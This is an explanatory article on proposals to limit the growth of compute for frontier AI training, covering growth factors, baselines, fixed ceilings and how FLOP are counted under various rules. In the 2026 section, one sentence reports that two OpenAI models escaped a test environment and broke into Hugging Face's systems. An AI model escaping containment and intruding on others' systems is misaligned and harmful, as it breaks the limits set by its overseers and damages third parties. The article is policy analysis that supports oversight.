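# Voluntary limits on the growth of compute for frontier AI training

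## The proposal to limit compute growth and the terms it uses

A voluntary limit on compute growth is an agreement among AI developers to limit how fast they increase the computing power, or compute, used to create new models. OpenAI raised the idea in its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, by which OpenAI means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI wrote that it may at some point be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit "the rate of growth of compute ...". No group of developers had announced such an agreement by early December 2026.

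The proposal doesn't commit anyone to anything, because OpenAI qualified the growth limit with "at some point" and "may be". OpenAI was more definite about independent audits before release, which it called for in the same paragraph and promised to describe in more detail later that year.

The proposal also left out nearly all the details an agreement would need. "The most advanced efforts" could mean three American companies or every developer with a large enough computer, including Chinese developers. OpenAI didn't specify a growth rate, and a limit that lets compute double each year is very different from one that lets it grow tenfold. "Compute used for creating new models" might cover only the training run that produces a released model, or it might also include the experiments before that run and models that nobody outside the company sees. OpenAI also didn't say who would check compliance.

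The purpose of slowing down is clearer. Later in the statement, OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", if only to give society time to adapt. It is unclear how anyone would recognise such a juncture. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* imagines ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. The blogger asked whether there is a single point at which everyone notices that the threat has become real.

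### Training runs and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. To train the model, a program gives it a passage, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual next token, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. A training run is one complete instance of this process, and a frontier training run is one that a developer hopes will match or beat the best existing model. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he wrote as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed" through a simple optimisation step repeated on a hard-to-imagine amount of compute.

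Predicting large amounts of data in this way is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards the better ones. Pachocki told the journal *Nature* that this later stage matters even more in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence* (2025), he also questioned whether the two stages should count as separate. If they should not, that would complicate any attempt to limit only one of them.

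Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. It uses compute but doesn't change the model's parameters. The boundary between inference and training is also unclear, because a model in the reinforcement learning stage has to generate attempts before they can be scored.

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) without a break, the total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twice as many chips would reach the same total in 50 days, so under a limit on the total, a developer could still finish sooner by buying more hardware.

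The proposal counts compute mostly because developers relied on increasing it to improve their models, and this worked. When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it was the largest neural network anyone had trained, by more than a factor of ten. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many people expected diminishing returns from the increase in size, but that the returns continued. Pachocki dates OpenAI's confidence in scaling to around 2017, when several projects had shown consistent gains from it and the company sought far more compute than it had planned to use.

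He does not deny that better algorithms matter, but he sees them as discoveries made along the way and says that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If he is right, limiting compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. Otherwise, developers would keep improving their models through better methods, and the limit would slow AI progress less than it appears to. His evidence is OpenAI's own history, but OpenAI organised its research around "very scalable directions", so it would naturally find that its best ideas needed scale.

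A more practical reason to limit compute is that it is hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten, reconstructing how OpenAI might reason, noted that compute "grows slowly and conspicuously". A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to gather $1 billion for bigger ones, and people notice when it orders them.

### Growth limits, ceilings, pauses and capability limits

Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers agree to a growth limit of 2× per year. The largest permitted run would be 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP next year and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP the year after. Developers never have to stop training, models can keep getting bigger, and the limit applies without anyone having to prove that something has gone wrong.

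A fixed ceiling would hold everyone at 10²⁶ FLOP. After five years, the growth limit would permit runs 32 times larger. A fixed threshold can also require disclosure instead of banning larger runs. For example, in its 2023 statement, OpenAI also asked that major governments have insight into training runs "above a certain scale".

A pause stops a defined activity for a period with a start and an end. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted OpenAI's sentence about compute growth and said that the point OpenAI had in mind had come. OpenAI had suggested limiting the rate of growth, whereas the letter called for a halt, and people have tended to conflate the two since.

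Later designs for a pause are more conditional. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities stops certain research and development. Other developers then do the same, and they investigate the problem during the pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts from a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their compute for inference. The chips would still run at full load, so a pause on capabilities need not reduce compute use.

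*Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI's leaders in May 2023, suggested that developers could collectively agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The wording is similar to the February sentence, but the two limits differ in how they treat efficiency gains. If someone finds a training method that gets the same performance from half the compute, a developer under a compute limit may use the whole saving to build a stronger model. Under a capability limit, the developer may use the saving only to reach the permitted capability with less compute. OpenAI had suggested limits on two different quantities within about three months, without giving a figure for either.

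Capability is harder to measure than FLOP. The most concrete attempt so far came on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). On OpenAI's main evaluation data, log perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported that, under the plan, developers would commit not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the plan. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did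 not set a first limit or a date.

### The return of the idea in 2026

By then the usual word was "pacing", which meant deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping training. The discussion was driven by AI's growing part in its own development, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate. In 2023 OpenAI had worried about bigger computers, but the newer concern is that the models running on them will be used to develop better AI.

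On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment.

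Pachocki signed, and so did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The signatories agreed on little beyond the text. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported both comments. Schulman's is the closest in the episode to the 2023 proposal, but it doesn't specify what the rules should limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's remark on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development"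 so that society has time to adjust to new levels of capability.

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* followed on 6 September, and of the 2026 texts it comes closest to discussing compute. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars. He attributes AI progress to larger computers, so by "scaling" he presumably means increasing compute. But he gives no amount or rate, and "as needed" leaves the decision with OpenAI. He also grants that the need for defences against other AI is a strong argument for training smarter models quickly.

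About a week later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a plan in three steps. First, companies would take in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought they would need government help with the legal obstacles to this coordination. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Like OpenAI's 2023 sentence, the second step has leading developers agree to limit a rate, but here it is the rate of AI progress. Amodei's outline doesn't name any quantity of compute, and he says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training.

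Others take the word to mean even less. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's call and then said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would limit releases but not training runs. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The letter presented the framework as a supplement to government action, because the technology was likely to move faster than lawmakers could.

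### Why slow down now, and who should decide

Amodei thinks the calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because developers could have learned little about alignment in the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment problems to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show both what works and what goes wrong. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

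In 2023, Astral Codex Ten guessed that OpenAI was reasoning in much the same way, but doubted the argument. Alignment researchers told the blogger that they already had plenty to do with existing models and would prefer to understand those before the next generation arrived. This evidence comes from a handful of private conversations, and Amodei may well be right that researchers can learn more from today's models. But his test ignores that time is also useful for building institutions. The statement he signed in July says that the tools for pacing do not exist, and a slower 2023 could have given people time to build them.

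The 2023 post also made a prediction that applies to any voluntary limit. A plan to race now and slow down later works only if the companies become "model citizens" when the stakes rise, and spend their lead on safety instead of on lucrative products. Dave Karpf (2026) takes up this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Whether a compute limit would favour the leader depends on its form. A single cap for all companies lets the followers catch up, while a cap on each company's own growth keeps the ranking as it is.

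By November Amodei had moved some way towards his critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but most of his proposal is an outline for legislation whose five principles include speed limits on self-improvement. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures, such as a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors, as first steps towards that framework. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wrote that voluntary action by individual companies would not be enough and that only a law could secure wide compliance.

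## How a limit on growth would be written

Whether companies adopt a growth limit themselves or a legislature imposes one, each developer has to be able to work out how large its next training run may be. The simplest rule is:

largest permitted run at time *t* = *C*₀ × *g*ᵗ

*C*₀ is the baseline, the largest run the agreement permits on the day it starts. The yearly growth factor is *g*, and *t* is the number of years since the start. If *g* is 1, the limit stays fixed, and if *g* is below 1, it falls every year.

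The table compares growth at 5× a year, about the recent trend, with a limit of 2× a year, both from an example baseline of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that xAI used roughly this much to train its model Grok 4. As of September 2025, that was the institute's largest published estimate for any model.

| Years after the start | At 5× a year (FLOP) | At 2× a year (FLOP) | Ratio |
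|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁷ | about 16 |

After two years, the largest permitted run is about a sixth of the size it would have reached on trend. Developers can still reach 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but it takes them about 4.6 years instead of two. At these rates, each year of growth on trend takes 2.3 years under the limit.

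Training runs last for months, so the agreement also has to specify which day's limit applies. A limit that doubles each year rises by about a fifth over a 100-day run. Using the first day is simpler, because developers choose the size of a run before they start it.

### The growth factor

The 5× figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November. Training compute for frontier language models has grown by that factor each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trend covers models that ranked among the five largest when they came out, and their compute grew about 10,000-fold over that period. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year, which over two years means growth of between 16-fold and 36-fold. In an earlier analysis, with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended a figure of 4–5×.

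A limit slows developers down only if *g* is lower than the growth that would have happened anyway, and the past rate may not last. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, which developers can't lengthen indefinitely, and thinks overall growth could slow after 2027 for this reason. If nothing replaced that third, growth of 5× a year would fall to roughly 3×. Developers could make up for it by training on more chips, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing by 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. A limit of 3× a year is therefore below the historical trend but might no longer slow anyone down by 2028.

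It is harder to estimate how much a lower *g* would improve safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI restraint, assumes that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace of research. The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the pace doubles every year. If a 2× limit held compute to one doubling a year, the same formula implies that research would still speed up, but by about 41% a year. This is a rough guide at best, because the model concerns all research compute rather than the largest run, and the relationship between compute and pace is an assumption.

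### When the best model is not the largest

A limit on the largest training run may also fail to constrain developers because they find another way to improve their models. OpenAI probably used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

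Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new techniques in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, which let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of old-style post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of new-style post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

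Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the very largest runs kept growing much faster. If developers had adopted a limit of 2× a year when GPT-4 came out, with GPT-4 as the baseline, the limit would have permitted runs 5.7 times larger than GPT-4 by September 2025. Most of the best models would have complied without their developers changing anything. Only a limit below about 1.55× a year would have constrained them.

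OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, though whether to include them is a matter of definition. It also expected the dip in compute for the final run to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute, and after that developers could only keep increasing it by making the whole run bigger. If so, a limit on the largest run could have no effect for a few years and then suddenly begin to constrain developers.

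### Choosing the baseline

Negotiators would first have to find out how large the largest run is. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, as it had a year earlier, even though the trend implies that the largest run would have grown fivefold in that time. Either nobody had trained anything larger, or the companies that had done so hadn't published enough for an estimate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes larger runs exist and puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

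This unofficial estimate is 2.6 times the Grok 4 figure. If the agreement started from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and allowed growth of 2× a year, a signatory that had already used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a training run could not repeat that run for more than 16 months. The companies would therefore have to show each other their real figures before they could agree on *C*₀.

The next choice is between one baseline for the whole industry and a separate one for each company. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained its 2025 model Claude Opus 4 on about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels the figure speculative. If a follower started from that figure and the leader started from xAI's Grok 4, an industry-wide limit of 2× a year would let both train a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two years. That is fourfold growth for the leader and 13-fold for the follower, which could keep growing at 3.7× a year while the leader slowed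 to 2×. With separate baselines, the follower could use only 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years, barely more than the leader used at the start.

It is also unclear which company is the leader. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers had in use at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI comes first with about 1.74 million, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million, Anthropic with 1.19 million and Meta's superintelligence group with about 1 million. SpaceXAI, the current listing for the company that trained Grok 4, comes last with 615,000, even though it has done the largest known training run. SpaceXAI would benefit if the agreement based each company's limit on its largest past run, while OpenAI would do better if the limit were based on capacity. Any baseline that depends on past runs also gives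 companies a reason to do one very large run before the reference date.

New entrants fare worst under separate baselines. A company that has never trained a model has a baseline of zero, so a limit that doubles every year would stay at zero. An agreement would therefore need a threshold below which anyone may train freely. It could also let companies that are behind grow faster until they reach an industry-wide limit. If the follower in the example could grow by 4× a year while the industry-wide limit rose by 2×, it would catch up after about 21 months. Faster growth would make the agreement easier for followers to accept, but more companies would be working at the frontier.

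### Unused growth

Under the formula, the limit depends only on the date, so a developer that trains nothing for two years may then start a run four times larger than it could have at the beginning. The agreement could instead tie each year's limit to the developer's largest run of the previous year. Developers could not then carry unused growth forward, so each would have a reason to train at the maximum every year, whether or not it needed the model.

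Saving unused growth also has a drawback, because developers tend to scale up in jumps. At 2× a year, a company could save enough growth in 6.6 years for a hundredfold jump, the size of the jump between older GPT generations. If it kept buying chips in the meantime, it would have a compute overhang, meaning capacity that it had not been using for frontier training and could apply all at once. The jump would comply with the formula but defeat the purpose OpenAI gave for slowing down, which was to give society time to adapt. An extra clause could prevent this by limiting each run to, say, four times the size of the largest one the same developer has already trained and tested. The clause would have to exempt small models, or newcomers would need years of gradually larger runs to reach the frontier.

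### Fixed ceilings

Detailed proposals for limiting compute have mostly used a fixed ceiling. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a personal essay by Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, argues for hard caps on both training and running AI systems, backed by law and by security features in the chips. Its example caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. US developers would also have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The training cap is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. From that level, a developer growing at 2× a year would reach the cap in a year, and one growing on trend would reach it in about five months. The cap on running speed is meant to keep AI from operating too quickly, and corresponds to the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. OpenAI's proposal had no similar cap.

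*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far lower ceiling. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times less than Grok 4 used. Even retraining DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be banned. The draft would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP. It allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

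Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute would be dangerous. Others facing the same uncertainty have chosen very different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier proposals that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre's limit is a million times the lowest of these.

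The effect on competition depends on whether the ceiling is above or below the compute used to train existing models. Aguirre's ceiling is above every training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, so followers could catch up with the leader before everyone had to stop at the same limit. The draft treaty's ceiling is far below the frontier, but it allows people to keep using current models. The leaders would therefore keep models that nobody else could train, which would preserve their lead.

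A fixed ceiling becomes easier for new developers to reach every year. *Certified Safe* (2024) calculates that a model with the capabilities then associated with 10²⁶ FLOP cost over $150 million to train and would cost $1 million by 2028. Most of that fall depends on better algorithms. Cheaper hardware alone would reduce the cost to about $30 million over four years, at the 49% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI measures.

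As costs fall, more models reach any given level of training compute. The first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trend continues, there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 by the end of 2028. One company can make several of these models, but a fixed voluntary ceiling would still probably need more signatories each year. A rising limit has less of this problem, because the compute newcomers need to reach it also rises.

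### Changing the limit over time

Ceilings and growth factors both need a way to change. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) suggests lowering the permitted compute over time to offset better algorithms, which means a *g* below 1. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To offset that completely, *g* would have to be about one third.

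The draft treaty also lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless a council approves it. The United States and China each have a veto on that council. Companies in a voluntary agreement would have no such official, so it would matter a great deal what happens when they fail to agree. A company that wants a looser limit would have to persuade the others if the old growth factor stayed in force, but would only have to wait if the agreement expired unless everyone renewed it.

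A stepwise rule requires a developer to pass tests each time its compute grows by a set multiple, instead of fixing a yearly rate. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for matching safety measures to its models' capabilities, required new tests for dangerous capabilities at each fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. If raw training compute grows 5× a year, it quadruples in about ten months. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute quadruples in about six. A developer that passes the tests can take the next step as soon as it has the chips, so the rule limits how much compute can grow between tests but not how fast it grows. Leaders would have to design tests for capabilities that no model has had before. Followers could reuse those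 tests, while entrants would need the staff to run them.

Growth could also depend on safety evidence. OpenAI's 2023 statement suggested both a limit on growth and independent review before training future systems. It presented these as separate measures, but an agreement could combine them by letting the limit rise only after a successful review. If the limit started at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and rose fourfold with each approval, a developer that passed two reviews could train with up to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

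Making growth depend on evidence changes what a company gains from safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models proposals for pacing AI, points out that compute used for safety can't also serve customers or advance the frontier. Under an ordinary growth limit, safety work therefore still takes compute away from those uses. Under a limit tied to evidence, the same work also earns the company permission for a larger run.

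The difficulty is deciding how much evidence is enough. Aguirre would raise his cap only for something like provable safety guarantees. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting theirs, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. With standards this high, a conditional cap would stay fixed for many years. If companies judged their own evidence, the condition might not limit any of them.

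An agreement would also have to specify whether one company's safety evidence counts for the rest. If it does, the leader pays for the research and its rivals may use it to justify their own growth, even though they train their models differently. If each company needs its own evidence, entrants face a large expense before they have much revenue. *Taking control* (2023) proposes tiers that could spare them this expense: a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, a regulated band below it, and no restrictions on smaller models. In a voluntary version, the band could cover only runs close to the frontier, so a new company would need no safety evidence until it was about to compete with the leaders.

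## Counting the compute of a training run

Before any of these limits could apply, developers would have to agree on how to count the FLOP in a training run. An engineer can start from the model and calculate how many operations its training requires, or start from the hardware and calculate how many operations the chips performed. Companies may use either method under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count compute for the EU's AI Act.

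### Counting from the model

For most language models, this formula is a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the program first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

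A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A small model can take more compute than a larger one if it trains on more tokens. Another example, with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while a model with six times as many parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

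Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but only 100 billion are active for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give a figure ten times too high.

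The formula also leaves out some computation, including the work of relating the tokens in a passage to each other, which grows with the length of the passage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, permits approximations in its *Issue Brief* if together they change the total by less than 5%.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method uses what a developer knows about its chips:

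training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, it performs 3.96 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the example run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take a single chip about 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 8.4 million hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in 35 days. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

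The two methods agree here, but they are less independent than they look. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the count from the model by what the chips could have done at full speed. If they then put that utilisation into the hardware formula, they will get the original count back. The hardware count is a check on the first method only if the utilisation comes from somewhere else, such as measurements on the chips or similar runs on the same equipment.

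The Frontier Model Forum considers the model-based count more precise and often preferable, but suggests the hardware-based count for initial assessments. An outsider may have to use the hardware-based count, because a company's chip purchases are easier to find out about than the size of its model.

### Utilisation, number format and recomputation

If an assessor knows only that the example run took 8.4 million chip-hours on H100s, the estimate could be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 50%, which is above it. The Forum's version of the hardware method multiplies chip time by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation, which gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the true figure. This works as an upper bound for finding runs that need a closer look, but a developer close to a limit wouldn't accept it.

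Estimates based on chip-hours also depend on how many bits are used to store each number, because recent AI chips perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both count operations in either format equally, so a developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits can do the same amount of counted training in about half the time. An assessor who didn't know about the switch would underestimate the compute by a factor of about two. In 8-bit format, 8.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation would amount to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

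Chips can also work with whole numbers (integers), which a strict definition of FLOP would leave out. California's frontier AI law counts both integer and floating-point operations toward its threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A compute agreement would need similar wording.

With recomputation, the program saves memory by discarding intermediate results after making a prediction and calculating them again when it works backwards through the model. If it repeats the whole prediction step, it performs eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, which brings the total in the example to 1.6 × 10²⁵. The extra work doesn't improve the model, so the Forum and the Commission exclude it. An assessor who relied on the chips' activity records would include it and get a total a third too high.

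Under the EU guidelines, a company's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. If it reports 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure may be anywhere from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵. That margin is reasonable for deciding which companies have to notify a regulator. But under a growth limit of 2× a year, an extra 30% equals about four and a half months of growth, so the signatories would probably want a smaller margin. A 5% margin would equal less than four weeks of growth.

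### What to include in the total

The calculation so far covers only pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on other methods. These can use a lot of compute, but the rules often leave them out.

The table compares four sets of rules. Aguirre's come from an appendix to his essay proposing a fixed ceiling. New York's law, as amended in 2026, uses California's definition.

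| Does the total include... | European Commission | California, per Orrick | Frontier Model Forum | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning? | Yes, under a general rule | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| generating private synthetic data? | Yes, including discarded samples | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| training the larger model behind a distilled one? | No | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
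| failed and discarded runs? | No, if only people learn from them | Not specified | No | No, if a person discards them |
| later fine-tuning? | Yes, with a separate test for other companies | Yes | Not specified | Yes |

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model produced. As with reinforcement learning, the question is whether the total includes the compute used to generate the data or only the compute used to train on it.

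The European Commission includes both. As a general rule, companies should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a model generates 100 samples and its developer trains on the best 10, the developer has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10.

Including the compute used to generate training data can change the total a lot. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a model generates its own training data and the developer keeps one token in ten, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. A rule that counted only training would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute.

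The Commission makes two exceptions that a developer under a limit could use. It leaves out the compute for training reward models, which are separate models that score attempts. It also leaves out the compute for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, because a company may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. Read literally, the second exception would let a developer exclude the compute for its own synthetic data by publishing the data first. Publishing would also give the data to rivals, which makes this less attractive, but a group of cooperating companies might not object to sharing it.

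Aguirre would not make the exception for public data. His definition starts from a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed the result. If another model generated some of the training data, the total includes that model's compute too, and the count continues backwards until it reaches material that a person has significantly changed. This definition leaves fewer gaps, but nobody could calculate the total exactly for a model trained on the web, where much of the text now comes from AI models whose compute is unknown. An agreement based on it would need a cut-off, such as counting only the data that signatories or their suppliers generated on purpose.

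### Distilled and combined models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the larger model has 1 trillion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It then generates 1 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer includes this text in a 10-trillion-token dataset and trains a 20-billion-parameter model on that dataset, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

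Under the European Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's total is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold. This total includes the compute the larger model used to generate text, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Aguirre would include both, which brings the total to about 1.23 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 40 times as much.

Before its amendment, New York's law also covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a larger model, according to the National Law Review. A distilled model fell under the law because of how its developer made it, so its compute didn't need to be counted.

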